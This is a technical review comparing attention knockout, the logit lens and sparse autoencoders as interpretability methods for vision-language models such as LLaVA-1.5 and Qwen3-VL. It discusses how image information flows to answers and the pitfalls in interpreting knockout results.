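# Attention Knockout, the Logit Lens and Sparse Autoencoders in Vision-Language Models: A Comparison

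## What a vision-language model computes, and what each method measures

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also takes images. Given a photograph and a question, it produces an answer one word piece at a time, as a text-only chatbot does. Most open VLMs join two separately trained networks: an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of vectors, and a large language model, which continues text. A small network called the connector converts the encoder's vectors into ones the language model accepts as input.

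A VLM learns the steps from pixels to an answer during training, and they are encoded in billions of numbers rather than written down by an engineer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover these steps, using three main tools for VLMs. Attention knockout cuts connections inside the model and records how the answer changes. The logit lens turns an internal vector into words. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits an internal vector into a few learned components. A researcher using any of the three might write that information about the cat "is in the middle layers", but the claim means something different for each tool.

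### From pixels to the next word

LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open VLM, is a convenient example because its parts are simple. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li et al., 2023) builds it from CLIP-ViT-L-336px, an encoder trained to match pictures with captions, and Vicuna-7B, a language model tuned for conversation, connected by a two-layer network. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong et al., 2024) reports that the language model holds more than 95% of the parameters. Most research on this kind of model concerns the language model.

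The encoder divides an image of 336 × 336 pixels into a 24 × 24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 pixels wide. Every patch can exchange information with every other, so in a photo of a bedroom, the output vector for a patch of bedspread also contains some information about the rest of the room. *X-LLaVA* (2024) gives the output as 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. The connector maps each vector to the width of the language model's word embeddings, which produces the visual tokens. Each visual token occupies one position in the language model's input sequence and represents one image patch or, in some other models, a few merged patches.

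*Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025) describes the usual input order as a system prompt, then the visual tokens, then the question. The image takes up far more positions than a short question such as "What is on the bed?"

The sequence then passes through the language model's 32 layers (the encoder has 24 of its own, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026)). After each layer *l* the model holds one vector at each position *i*, the hidden state *h*ᵢ(*l*). A layer changes it only by adding to it:

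*h*ᵢ(*l*) = *h*ᵢ(*l*−1) + *a*ᵢ(*l*) + *f*ᵢ(*l*)

Here *a* is the output of the attention sublayer and *f* is the output of the MLP sublayer, a small feed-forward network. The running sum at a position is the residual stream. Because every layer adds to the same sum, the logit lens assumes, with some justification, that a state from layer 20 can be interpreted using the output head normally applied after layer 32.

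The attention sublayer takes a weighted average over positions. Each position produces a query, a key and a value (three linear transformations of its hidden state), and the weights on the values are

softmax( *QK*ᵀ / √*d* + *M* )

where *d* is the length of a query vector. *M* is the causal mask. Its entry is 0 where the source position comes at or before the position that is reading, and −∞ where it comes after. The softmax turns −∞ into a weight of exactly zero, so no position can take anything from a later one. Several attention heads do this in parallel in each layer. The connection by which one position reads from an earlier one in a given layer is an attention edge.

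The prediction comes from the last position alone, that is, the final input token. The model normalises its hidden state after layer 32, multiplies it by the unembedding (a matrix with one row for every word piece in the vocabulary) and applies a softmax:

*P* = softmax( *W* · norm(*h*_last(32)) )

The model outputs a probability for every word piece, appends the piece it picks, and runs again. Neo and colleagues' test set of 100 images includes the question about the bed. They made the answers easier to study by starting each one with "It is a". The next piece is then normally the name of the object, so one probability captures the whole answer.

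### What the causal mask rules out

The MLP and the normalisation work on one position at a time, so only attention moves information between positions. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) bases its method on this fact. If the last position of LLaVA-1.5 contains information about a cat in the photograph, attention edges carried it there, either directly from the visual tokens or through the question tokens.

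The mask also means that when the image comes before the question, the hidden states at the visual tokens cannot depend on the question. The vectors that enter the first layer come from the encoder and the connector, which never receive the question. In each later layer, the state at a visual token draws only on states at or before its own position, all of which precede the question. So the 576 visual tokens have the same hidden states in all 32 layers whether the user asks about the bed or the wallpaper.

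*Read Together, Answer Apart* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) relies on this when it packs up to 16 questions about one image into a prompt, because any effect of one question on another must arise in the text positions. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of placing the question before or after the image. It compared the visual-token states of Qwen3-VL-8B with those for the image alone, using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction. With the question after the image, the mean was 0.91, and the paper attributes the remaining difference to the system prompt, which comes before the image. With the question first, the mean fell to 0.86, and to 0.62 in the most affected patches.

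In an image-first prompt, the logit lens gives the same words at a visual token whatever the question, and the same SAE features are active there. Findings at those positions therefore describe what information the image makes available, but they can't show which part of it the model uses for a particular question, because that selection happens later in the sequence. The order of image and question is worth checking before relying on this rule. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the original LLaVA, describes placing the image before or after the first question at random during training.

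Some models let image tokens attend to the text that follows them. PaliGemma, a 3-billion-parameter VLM from Google, applies a causal mask only to the answer, not to the image or the prompt. Beyer, Steiner and colleagues (*PaliGemma*, 2024) chose this so that image tokens can "lookahead" at the task and update their states accordingly. A logit lens reading at a PaliGemma image patch may therefore change with the question.

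Gemma 3 is an intermediate case. According to *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), it pools 4,096 patches into 256 visual tokens and lets those tokens attend to one another in both directions. Each token can therefore draw on the whole image, but not on a question that comes after it, so the argument above still holds if we treat the image as one block.

Llama-3.2-Vision has no visual tokens in its text sequence. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a design with a cross-attention layer after every fourth self-attention layer, which lets text positions attend directly to the image encoder's output. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that 8 of the 11B model's 40 layers are cross-attention layers. To cut the path from the image, a researcher has to block it in those eight layers. The logit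 lens can decode only text positions, because the language model has no image positions.

### Three measurements of one answer

Suppose the photograph shows a cat asleep on a bed, and LLaVA-1.5 continues "It is a" with "cat".

Attention knockout tests whether the model's answer depends on a particular attention path. The researcher picks a set of edges, for instance those from the visual tokens on the cat to the last position in layers 15 to 24, and sets their mask entries to −∞. The researcher then reruns the model without changing anything else and compares the probability of "cat" before and after. Mor Geva and colleagues introduced the technique in 2023 to trace how text-only models retrieve facts. Neo and colleagues (Geva among them) and Zhang and colleagues applied it to images in 2024. *From Senses to Decisions* (2026), a study of models that take sound as well as video, used knockout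 instead of relying on attention weights, which it found do not reliably show where information flows.

The logit lens tests whether a hidden state can be translated into words. The researcher takes the state at one visual token on the cat, for example after layer 25, and passes it through the final normalisation and unembedding as though it were the last layer's output at the last position. If "cat" ranks near the top of the output, the state is readable at that point. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed the method in 2020 for text models, where it has a clear reason to work, since training pushes the state at every position towards the next word. LLaVA's training scores the model only on the words of the answer, so the states at visual tokens have no such target. Neo and colleagues, who applied the lens to visual tokens in 2024, called its success there surprising.

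Researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find out what a hidden state is composed of. An SAE is a separate network, trained on a large number of hidden states to rebuild each one from a few active entries of a large dictionary. Each entry, called a feature, is a direction in the space of hidden states and has an activation on each token. The state at a token on the cat might break down into one feature that is active on fur, another on sleeping animals and several that no one can name. Researchers have to name the features after training, usually from the images on which each feature is most active. The SAE therefore depends less on vocabulary than the logit lens does, and it can have a feature for a texture that no single word piece expresses.

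Two groups, one led by Trenton Bricken and the other by Robert Huben and Hoagy Cunningham, applied SAEs to language models in 2023, and others trained them on CLIP in 2024. Later, *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) trained SAEs on the image encoders of two VLMs, Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B. *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models*, an ICLR Blogposts review of the field's methods, is therefore out of date in reporting that nobody had applied SAEs to VLMs. The 2026 SAEs use encoder states from before the connector, while the lens and knockout results for LLaVA concern the language model, so an "SAE feature of a VLM" can come from either the image encoder or the language model.

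### Necessary, sufficient, readable

A component (a path, state or feature) is **necessary** for an answer if removing it stops the model from giving that answer while the rest of the model runs as usual. It is **sufficient** if supplying it alone produces the answer in a run that would otherwise fail. The ICLR Blogposts review links these properties to opposite forms of activation patching, which replaces a hidden state with the one from another input. Researchers test necessity by patching a state from a corrupted image into a run on the intact image. They test sufficiency by patching one clean state into a run on the corrupted image and checking whether the model answers "cat" again.

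Necessity and sufficiency do not imply each other. If two sets of tokens both carry the information about a cat, either may be sufficient, but neither is necessary because the other still supplies it. Such redundancy occurs in practice. In the hallucination study by Liu and colleagues, the effect of restoring a whole group of components together was, on average across five VLMs, only 0.32 times the sum of their separate effects, because the components carried much the same information. A component that works only together with another can be necessary without being sufficient.

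A removal experiment also shows only whether the part removed was necessary. When Abhinandan and colleagues placed the question after the image and cut every edge from the last position of Qwen3-VL-8B to the image, in all 36 layers, accuracy did not change. Cutting the edges to the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points. For those questions, then, the model did not need the direct path from the image to the last position. The question tokens had already attended to the image and could pass its content on.

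A state is **readable** if the model's own unembedding turns it into words that fit the image. Information is **readable but unused**, for a given answer, if the logit lens shows it at some state and removing it from that state doesn't change the answer. Showing this takes both a lens reading and an intervention that changes the state that was read. Neo and colleagues found a case that nearly qualifies. In a picture of apples, the lens gave number words, possibly a count, at background patches. When they replaced those visual tokens at the input with an average vector, the model's description didn't change, but the lens still gave the number words. So the words did not originate in those patches, and the replacement never removed them from the later states, where the model could still have used them. Blocking other positions from attending to those patches would have been a better test.

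There is stronger evidence for the reverse case, in which a state is necessary but unreadable. Decoding the connector's output through the vocabulary gives no meaningful words. But when Neo and colleagues replaced the visual tokens on an object and their immediate neighbours with the average vector, about 87% of LLaVA-1.5's correct answers to questions like the one about the bed became wrong. Replacing 40 random tokens made none of them wrong. A blank or garbled lens reading is therefore no evidence that a state lacks the information. Conversely, an SAE feature can be active on the cat and help reconstruct the state there even when removing the feature doesn't change the answer.

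## Attention knockout: cutting the path from image to answer

Only attention moves information between positions in a VLM, so researchers can cut a route by blocking the attention edges along it. If the answer then becomes less likely, the model relied on information that travelled along that route. Geva and colleagues introduced attention knockout in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), and Zhang and colleagues used it to find where a VLM combines information from the image and the question. Later papers extended it from one-word answers to full descriptions and written reasoning, with results that complicate the earlier findings.

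### The procedure

One question in Zhang and colleagues' dataset asks whether a door is wood or metal, and the correct answer is "Wood". Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the question tokens need to attend to the image in the model's early layers.

1. Choose the source positions *S* (here the visual tokens) and the target positions *T* (the question tokens).
2. Choose a window of layers, for instance layers 0 to 8.
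3. In those layers, and in every attention head, set the mask entry to −∞ wherever a position in *T* would read from a position in *S*.
4. Run the model again on the same image and question, and record the new probability of "Wood".

If *t* is the position that reads and *s* the position it reads from, step 3 replaces the causal mask with

*M*[*t*, *s*] = −∞ if *s* > *t*, or if *s* ∈ *S* and *t* ∈ *T*; otherwise 0

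The first condition is the ordinary causal mask and the second is the knockout. The softmax then shares the blocked positions' weight among the positions that remain. The model's parameters stay the same. (Anyone who implements this from Zhang and colleagues' printed formula should check the indices. Taken literally, the formula stops the image from reading the question, which the causal mask already does. Their text makes the intended direction clear.)

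The result is a relative change in probability. If the answer had probability *p*₁ in the normal run and *p*₂ after the cut, the change is

(*p*₂ − *p*₁) / *p*₁ × 100%

A fall from 0.80 to 0.32 therefore counts as −60%. The model might still answer "Wood" at 0.32 if no other word scores higher, so a large drop on this measure doesn't necessarily mean the answer is wrong.

The choice of window matters because information can get around a cut that covers a single layer. *Dissecting Recall* lists among its limitations that the two positions may already have exchanged information in earlier layers. Zhang and colleagues cut nine layers at a time, centered on each layer in turn, so the value they plot at layer 10 comes from a run with roughly layers 6 to 14 cut. In a 40-layer model, that leaves 31 layers intact. They also tried windows of 1 to 15 layers and found the same overall pattern, though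 wider windows produced deeper drops, and separate drops began to merge.

### What knockout leaves in place

Deleting a visual token has a much wider effect than knockout, because no later position can attend to it. If a researcher only cuts the edges from the visual tokens to the last position, the question tokens can still attend to the visual tokens and carry information from them to the last position. Zhang and colleagues also tried deletion, to save computation. They removed all visual tokens from the final 20 layers of LLaVA-v1.6-13B, and accuracy held up on six question-answering datasets while inference time fell by about 40%. The saving was large because an image took up about 2,022 positions on average, compared with 11 for a question. Knockout doesn't save this computation, because the model still computes a state at every blocked position.

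Some papers use the word "knockout" for removing a whole attention head. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies prompts that overstate a count, such as a request to describe four waterlilies in a picture of three. It replaces the output of selected heads with an average value and calls this "attention head knockouts". Removing three heads from Qwen2-VL-7B, and ten each from LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Janus-Pro-7B, reduced the share of responses that repeated the false number from 43–64% to 1–10%. Removing random heads from the same layers had little effect. This experiment identifies which heads matter, but removing a head blocks the information it carries between all pairs of positions. Edge knockout instead blocks one chosen set of connections in every head.

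In their appendix, Zhang and colleagues also use a "module knockout", which sets the whole output of an attention or MLP sublayer to zero at the question positions. This measures how much the sublayer contributes, regardless of where the information came from.

An attention map shows the softmax weights from an ordinary run. It takes almost no extra compute to produce, but because nothing in the model has changed, it can't show whether the answer would have been different without a given edge. *What's in the Image?* (Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, 2024) gives an example from InternVL2-76B. As the model describes an image, the generated words put much of their attention on the image in layers 0 to 5, then far less, then somewhat more again in layers 20 to 40. Cutting the edges from the image to the generated words everywhere except layers 20 to 40 left the objects named in the descriptions nearly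 unchanged, although the map alone might suggest that the first layers were the important ones.

### Two transfers from the image to the question

Zhang and colleagues took their questions from the validation set of GQA, a collection of questions about real photographs in which annotators have marked the objects. They chose six question types, which gave them 5,525 image-question pairs.

| GQA type | Example | Pairs | Second drop near layer 10 |
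| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChooseAttr | Whether a door is wood or metal | 1,000 | clear |
| ChooseCat | Which piece of furniture is striated, bed or door | 1,000 | clear |
| ChooseRel | Whether the door is right or left of the bed | 964 | clear |
| QueryAttr | Which part of the image the dog is in | 1,000 | clear |
| CompareAttr | What the bike and the dog have in common | 570 | smaller |
| LogicalObj | Whether any women or men are running | 991 | smaller |

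They kept question types on which LLaVA-1.5-13B scored above 80%, and analysed only questions that the model being studied answered correctly. The results therefore show how these models get such questions right, but provide little evidence about errors. The four models were Llama3-LLaVA-NEXT-8B, LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.5-13B. All four use the same CLIP image encoder, and the main results come from LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers.

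The first experiment blocked the last position from attending to the question, the image or itself. Blocking attention to the question lowered the answer's probability by up to about 30% on ChooseAttr, with the largest losses in the middle layers. The plotted losses stay below about 18% on the other five question types, and below about 7% on the yes/no questions of LogicalObj. Blocking attention to the image made little difference on most types, with a slight effect on QueryAttr. Blocking the last position's attention to itself made almost no difference, so the last token contributes hardly anything of its own.

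If the last position doesn't need to read the image, the image information must come through the question. Cutting the question tokens from the image showed that it does. With the window around layers 0 to 4, the answer's probability fell by about 60% on average across the six types. It recovered for later windows, then fell again around layer 10, by about 21% on average for the four types with a clear second drop. Above those layers the cut had little effect. So in this model, information moves from the image to the question tokens in two early steps, then from the question tokens to the last position in the middle layers. This order fits the logit lens results, in which the answer first becomes readable at the last position in the same middle layers.

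Blocking attention from the question to the image causes a 60% drop, while blocking attention from the last position to the question causes a drop of at most 30%, even though all the information supposedly passes through both connections. A likely reason is that the knockout window covers only nine layers. Once the question tokens hold the answer, the last position can get it from them in any layer, so many other layers remain available. The early transfer from image to question seems to have fewer alternatives.

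To find out what information moves in each step, Zhang and colleagues split the visual tokens into relevant patches, which overlap the bounding box of an object in the question, and other patches. For the door question, the relevant patches are the ones on the door. They then blocked each group separately from the question tokens. Blocking the other patches produced most of the first drop, and blocking the relevant patches produced most of the second. They interpret this to mean that the question tokens first receive general information about the whole scene and later receive details of the relevant object.

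The second half of that interpretation has better support than the first. When the object is small, cutting the other patches removes far more edges, and this alone might deepen the early drop. It can't explain the later layers, where the smaller group has the larger effect. Zhang and colleagues did rule out another explanation. Image encoders tend to store information about the whole picture in a few patches with unusually large vectors, which could have made background patches look important. They excluded these patches, an average of 3.3 of the 576 per image, and got the same result.

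The other three models show broadly the same pattern, though the first drop is considerably smaller in LLaVA-1.5-7B. In Llama3-LLaVA-NEXT-8B, cutting the whole image from the question seems to cause one drop, and the two steps appear only when the patches are split. The pattern also held on OKVQA and A-OKVQA, two datasets whose questions require outside knowledge. *From Senses to Decisions* reports a similar route for sound and video in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, where cutting both inputs from the question caused large drops in the middle layers and cutting them from the last position caused almost none.

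### Where in the question the information goes

Three of the six question types name two possible answers, so "Wood" is already in the prompt before the model produces it. On ChooseAttr and ChooseCat, blocking attention from the last position to the correct option lowered the answer's probability, while blocking it to the wrong option raised it. Blocking attention to the rest of the question had little effect. During the second transfer, image information went to the correct option and hardly at all to the wrong one. The model therefore seems to have begun matching the image to one of the two options by about layer 10, well before the result reaches the last position.

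Word order also matters. In ChooseAttr and ChooseCat, the options come at the end of the question, so the causal mask lets their tokens attend to everything before them. In ChooseRel, the options sit in the middle, and blocking attention from the last position to the correct option had no significant effect. Most of the image information in that task went to question words other than the options and the object names.

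So whether image information passes through the question depends partly on how the question is phrased. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) supports this with a different method, activation patching. Adding a list of possible answers to an object-recognition prompt made Qwen3-VL-4B rely more on its text tokens. Zhang and colleagues' results are good evidence about short GQA-style questions, but weaker evidence that VLMs always send image information through the question.

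Their comparison with text suggests that the model does process images unusually. They replaced the image with a detailed written caption and gave it to Vicuna-13B, the language model inside LLaVA-1.5-13B. In the lower layers, the last position now took information directly from the caption, which it had hardly done with the image.

### Descriptions instead of single words

Kaduri and colleagues used a more demanding task. They showed 80 photographs to InternVL2-76B, each with the prompt "describe the image". This prompt, which they call the query, names no object and offers no options. It makes up under 5% of the tokens, but in an ordinary run it receives more than 60% of the attention from the generated words.

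The researchers had GPT-4 list the objects in the original description and in the one produced after the knockout, then computed an F1 score from the two lists, because a description has no single answer whose probability could serve as a score. F1 combines precision (the share of objects in the new description that were also in the old one) with recall (the share of objects in the old description that were also in the new one). GPT-4 agreed with human raters about 96% of the time on whether a description mentioned an object. But lists of this kind are never quite consistent, and even a knockout with hardly any effect scored only about 0.8, so that is the baseline for the other scores.

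They tested three cuts, at first in every layer:

- **From the image to the generated words.** The words could learn about the image only through the query tokens. F1 was 0.4.
- **From the image to the query tokens.** The generated words could still read the image directly. F1 was 0.
- **From the image to both.** No text position could read the image.

The first result means that the states at three generic words, and at the tokens around them in the prompt, hold enough information for the model to name about half of what it would normally mention. Information about the main subject of the picture still reaches the answer through the query, but information about smaller objects is mostly lost. Given a photograph of a black cat in a bathroom sink, the model still described a black cat in a white sink but left out the tap, the mouthwash and the toothpaste. Given a picture of pigeons around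 a bagel, it mentioned a pigeon, omitted the bagel, and falsely claimed that the bird was defecating.

The failure under the second cut is harder to interpret. The generated words had direct access to every visual token in every layer, yet the model described nothing. It only apologized, sometimes repeating the same apology, or said it had no access to an image. Kaduri and colleagues take this as proof that the query tokens hold an essential compressed version of the picture. But query tokens that have never read an image may closely resemble those of a prompt sent without one, and the model may have learned to decline such requests. In that case, the zero would show that the model needs the query tokens to detect that there is an image, but not how much of the picture they store. The F1 of 0.4 is better evidence on that point, because there the model did produce descriptions.

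The next experiment varied which layers were cut. When the cuts began after layer 40, F1 barely changed in any of the three configurations. F1 rose steeply with each additional layer left open between layers 20 and 40. Leaving only those layers open, about a quarter of the model's total, gave F1 scores of 0.75 to 0.81 in all three configurations, about as high as the scoring method allows. The much smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B showed the same pattern, but it needed about half of its layers (4 to 20).

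The researchers then checked where the model normally gets the objects that had disappeared under the first cut. They collected 231 such objects from 68 images and examined the attention maps of the words that name them. In the middle layers, attention peaked on the object or within one visual token of it in almost 73% of cases. The maps and the knockout support each other here, since the knockout shows that the model needs direct access for these objects and the maps show where it attends.

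Kaduri and colleagues found a similar division of labour in a practical test. They asked the model yes/no questions from the MME benchmark while keeping only the query tokens, only the few visual tokens that had received the most attention, or both. With the full image, the model answered about 85% correctly. The query tokens alone gave 61% and the top 2% of visual tokens alone gave 62%, only modestly better than the 50% or so expected from guessing. Together they gave 77%, and accuracy rose to 81% when the query was combined with the top 5% of visual tokens.

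This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that the position producing the answer hardly needs to read the image. Part of the difference comes from the number of layers cut, which was nine in one study and all of them in the other. But the task is the more likely explanation, because Abhinandan and colleagues also cut every layer and Qwen3-VL-8B lost no accuracy on their questions. A question about a door specifies what to collect from the image before the answer begins, whereas a request for a description doesn't, so the model has to read the image again for each new object.

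### Answers that include reasoning

In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) tested how a model's need for direct access to the image changes as it writes. They ran most of their experiments on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which has 64 layers, and repeated several on InternVL3-14B. The question-side cut stops the question tokens from attending to the image. The answer-side cut does the same for the last position and all the generated tokens, and it can start at a chosen layer or after a chosen number of generated tokens. States that the model computed before the cut stay available. The score is the loss in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a run that differs only in the answer-side cut.

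When Qwen2.5-VL-32B gave only a final answer, the results matched Zhang and colleagues' account. The model counted coloured shapes in artificial scenes and everyday objects in photographs from the TallyQA dataset. Cutting the question tokens off from the image reduced accuracy on both tasks. Cutting off the last position or the generated words had no measurable effect, whatever layer the cut started from. However, the transfer to the question tokens lasted longer than in LLaVA. On the artificial scenes, cuts starting as late as the low 40s still reduced accuracy, while on TallyQA, cuts starting above about layer 24 did not. The timing of Zhang and colleagues' two early steps therefore does not apply to VLMs in general.

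When the model reasoned in writing before answering, the answer-side cut did reduce accuracy, even though the question tokens had attended to the image as usual. On a set of 50 artificial scenes, the loss was 24 or 28 points, depending on the run's technical settings. When the cut began only after 32 generated tokens, the loss was about two thirds as large as with a cut near the start, and after 64 tokens it was small. The instruction to reason didn't cause the loss, which disappeared when the researchers kept the instruction but made the model answer at once. The model depended on the image while reasoning, although reasoning didn't improve its accuracy on TallyQA.

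Osaka and colleagues suspected that the model needs the image only while the text lacks the facts it requires. They tested this by adding descriptions to the prompt. A list of every object's colour, shape and position, without the count, removed the loss completely. The same list without the colours, which the question was about, didn't, and neither did unrelated text of the same length as the full list.

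A follow-up task showed this more clearly. The conversation already included a correct reply saying which quarter of a scene contained a particular object, such as the only red triangle, but not mentioning any blue objects. The next question asked how many blue objects were in that quarter. The researchers applied the answer-side cut either just before the model's reasoning named the first colour it needed or after the model had written enough to settle the count. The early cut lowered the score by 16.7 points and the late cut by 0.0. When the question tokens had also lost access to the image, the losses were 29.0 and 1.4 points.

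Osaka and colleagues tested whether a drop like this could simply mean that the cut disrupts the model. They left the edges open and replaced the stored keys and values at the visual tokens with those from an altered scene, in which recoloured objects changed the correct count. The swap moved the model's answers towards the new count if it was made before the model had written the colours, but not afterwards. Recolouring an object in a different quarter lowered accuracy by about one point. General disruption is an unlikely explanation because the answers followed the content of the new image.

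The visible text is only part of the explanation, however. In another experiment, the researchers replayed the first 64 tokens of an answer word for word, with the question tokens either able or unable to access the image. The model then continued on its own, with or without the answer-side cut.

| Source of the 64 tokens | Question tokens can read the image in the replay | Accuracy without the cut | Accuracy with the cut | Loss (points) |
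| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written with access | yes | 87% | 81% | 6 |
| Written with access | no | 80% | 66% | 14 |
| Written without access | yes | 83% | 67% | 16 |
| Written without access | no | 69% | 33% | 36 |

For each pair of rows the text is identical, and yet the loss is more than twice as large when the question tokens couldn't read the image. Their hidden states, or those of the replayed words, must therefore have carried image information that the words themselves didn't express. (Always giving the same number would score about 33%, so the model in the last row had nothing useful left.)

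The evidence that writing down the colours has an effect is narrower than the rest. It comes from one model and one artificial task. The rule that located the two points used the true colours of the scene, and no independent annotator checked it. By the later point, the model may also have already settled on a number. InternVL3-14B showed the same contrast between immediate and reasoned answers, but on the follow-up task the kind of description made much less difference. Osaka and colleagues add that a loss of zero doesn't prove the path is unused in a normal run, because a VLM can switch to another route when one is blocked, as Salazar and colleagues found.

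These experiments limit the earlier finding that the last position hardly needs the image. That finding holds for answers of a word or two, where the question tokens have already collected the relevant facts. In a longer answer, the model draws on the image again for facts it hasn't yet written down, which would also explain why Kaduri and colleagues' descriptions omitted the toothpaste but still mentioned the cat. This matters for the efficiency methods that these studies inspired, because a system that discards the visual tokens after a correct first answer may have thrown away information needed for the next question.

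## What a drop after knockout does and does not show

When a cut makes the right answer less likely, the usual conclusion is that the model uses the path the researcher cut. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. The cut removed what the path carries and changed nothing else.
2. A cut of the same size elsewhere in the model would have done less damage.
3. The path carries the fact that decides the answer, and not just a general signal that the prompt includes an image.

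Researchers also infer that a path is unused when knocking it out leaves the answer unchanged. This inference is valid only if the knockout blocked the path completely and no other part of the model compensated for it.

### Cutting the image also amplifies the text

The attention weights of a head at one position always sum to 1, so setting some of them to zero increases the others. Suppose a head at the last position puts weights of 0.1 and 0.2 on two image tokens and 0.3 and 0.4 on two text tokens. Knockout sets the image weights to zero, and the softmax divides the text weights by their sum, 0.7, which raises them to 0.43 and 0.57. Knockout therefore removes the head's input from the image tokens and also increases its input from the text tokens by 43%.

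To put this generally, let *m* be the share of attention on the image, *I* the weighted average of the image values and *T* the weighted average of the text values. Then

normal output = *m* · *I* + (1 − *m*) · *T*

output after the cut = *T*

change = *m* · (*T* − *I*)

The side effect grows with *m*. At *m* = 0.9, every text token gets ten times its normal weight. So knockout most distorts the heads that attend mainly to the image, which are the ones researchers usually want to test. If the answer changes, the cause might be the missing image information or the extra weight on the text.

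Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, describe the −∞ mask as equivalent to setting the image's weights and values to zero. This is true of the image positions, but the mask also makes the text weights grow, which their description omits. Their reason for avoiding the mask is instead that zero may be far from anything the head normally receives. They replace the image's keys and values with average ones, so the head still has image positions to attend to.

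A more direct solution is to keep the amount of attention on the image fixed and change only where in the image it goes. Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, did this for questions about two pictures. (Zhaoning Zhang is not the Zhang of the GQA experiments.) The first picture has one marked location and the second has four, labelled A to D, and the model must choose the one that matches. Zhang selected the heads in which the second picture's tokens attend most strongly to the matching location in the first, 32 in Qwen3-VL-8B and 16 in InternVL3.5-8B, and applied three operations to them:

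- **Block** removes their attention to the first picture.
- **Uniform** keeps the total attention on the first picture but spreads it evenly over that picture's tokens.
- **Shuffle** keeps the total and the individual weights but assigns the weights to different tokens of the first picture.

Uniform and Shuffle are mass-preserving knockouts. All other positions keep their normal weights, so amplified text can't explain a drop.

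Zhang also checked whether the operations produced hidden states of abnormal size, using a "norm band" from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the states' lengths in normal runs. Zhang decided in advance that an operation would pass if at most 5% of items fell outside the band. In the table, "copied shapes" means that the second picture repeats the four shapes of the first at new positions, and "two views" means that both pictures show the same scene. Each row covers 500 items.

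| Model and task | Normal accuracy | Drop in points: Uniform / Shuffle / Block | Items outside the band: Uniform / Shuffle / Block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, copied shapes | 41.2% | 17.2 / 18.2 / 17.4 | 4.6% / 5.6% / 49.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, two views | 76.2% | 32.2 / 31.8 / 21.2 | 5.6% / 5.8% / 15.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B, copied shapes | 48.6% | 20.2 / 22.0 / 22.4 | 3.6% / 2.0% / 2.0% |
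| InternVL3.5-8B, two views | 53.6% | 16.8 / 14.6 / 16.2 | 15.8% / 16.2% / 20.6% |

Uniform met the criterion on copied shapes in both models, while Shuffle and Block met it on those shapes only in InternVL3.5-8B. No operation met it on the two views. Zhang points out that on the two views, the drops for items inside the band are within 2 points of those for the full set.

The check matters most for Block in the first row. Among the items that stayed inside the band, the drop was only 3.1 points instead of 17.4, so most of the damage may have come from abnormal states. A researcher who ran only the standard knockout would have had weak evidence without knowing it. Uniform still supports the finding, with a drop of 18.0 points inside the band. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so this drop removed about all the accuracy above chance.

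On the two views, Uniform hurt Qwen3-VL-8B more than Block did. Either Block understates how much these heads matter, or evenly spread attention adds misleading content. The band also measures only a state's length, which can be normal even when its direction is not. I would therefore treat mass-preserving knockout as a good second test rather than a replacement for the first.

Knocking out Zhang's control heads lowered accuracy far less than knocking out the selected heads, by at most 6.8 points. The controls were ten random sets of heads from the same layers and three sets that attend to the first picture about as much as the selected heads do.

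### Whether other heads would do the same damage

A drop after masking 100 heads might only show that a model works badly with that many heads masked, whichever they are. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, tested this for "visual heads", which researchers usually find by ranking heads by how much attention they send to the relevant part of an image. The ranking depends on where the researcher measures attention from (the last position, the question tokens or the generated answer), the wording of the question and the image collection. Kadir and Sonntag combined these choices in 12 ways and took the top 100 heads of Qwen3-VL-8B each time. When they changed only where they measured attention from, a median of 49 of the 100 heads stayed the same, whereas the top-100 lists from two random halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 heads.

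To test whether the model needs a set of heads, they stop those heads from attending to any image token and ask a four-option question about what a photograph shows. They do this once with a matching photograph and once with an unrelated one that fits none of the options. The Necessity Contrast Score (NCS) is

NCS = (fall in *P*(correct), matching photo) − (fall in *P*(correct), unrelated photo)

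The subtraction is meant to cancel any general damage. One set was found from the attention of question tokens on ordinary photographs. For this set, *P*(correct) fell from 0.995 to 0.883 with the matching photo and rose from 0.217 to 0.230 with the unrelated one, so the NCS is 0.112 + 0.013 = 0.125.

The second term does little work, though. With an unrelated photo the model is already near chance, so general damage can hardly lower its score further. Kadir and Sonntag acknowledge this and compare the result with head sets that they chose because masking them might cause general damage:

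| Heads masked from the image | Number of heads | NCS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Found from question tokens | 100 | 0.125 |
| Most attention on the first prompt token | 100 | 0.007 |
| Most attention on text | 100 | 0.005 |
| All heads in three neighbouring layers | 96 | −0.001 |
| Random | 200 | 0.020 |
| Random | 400 | 0.025 |
| Most attention on the image | 100 | −0.002 |

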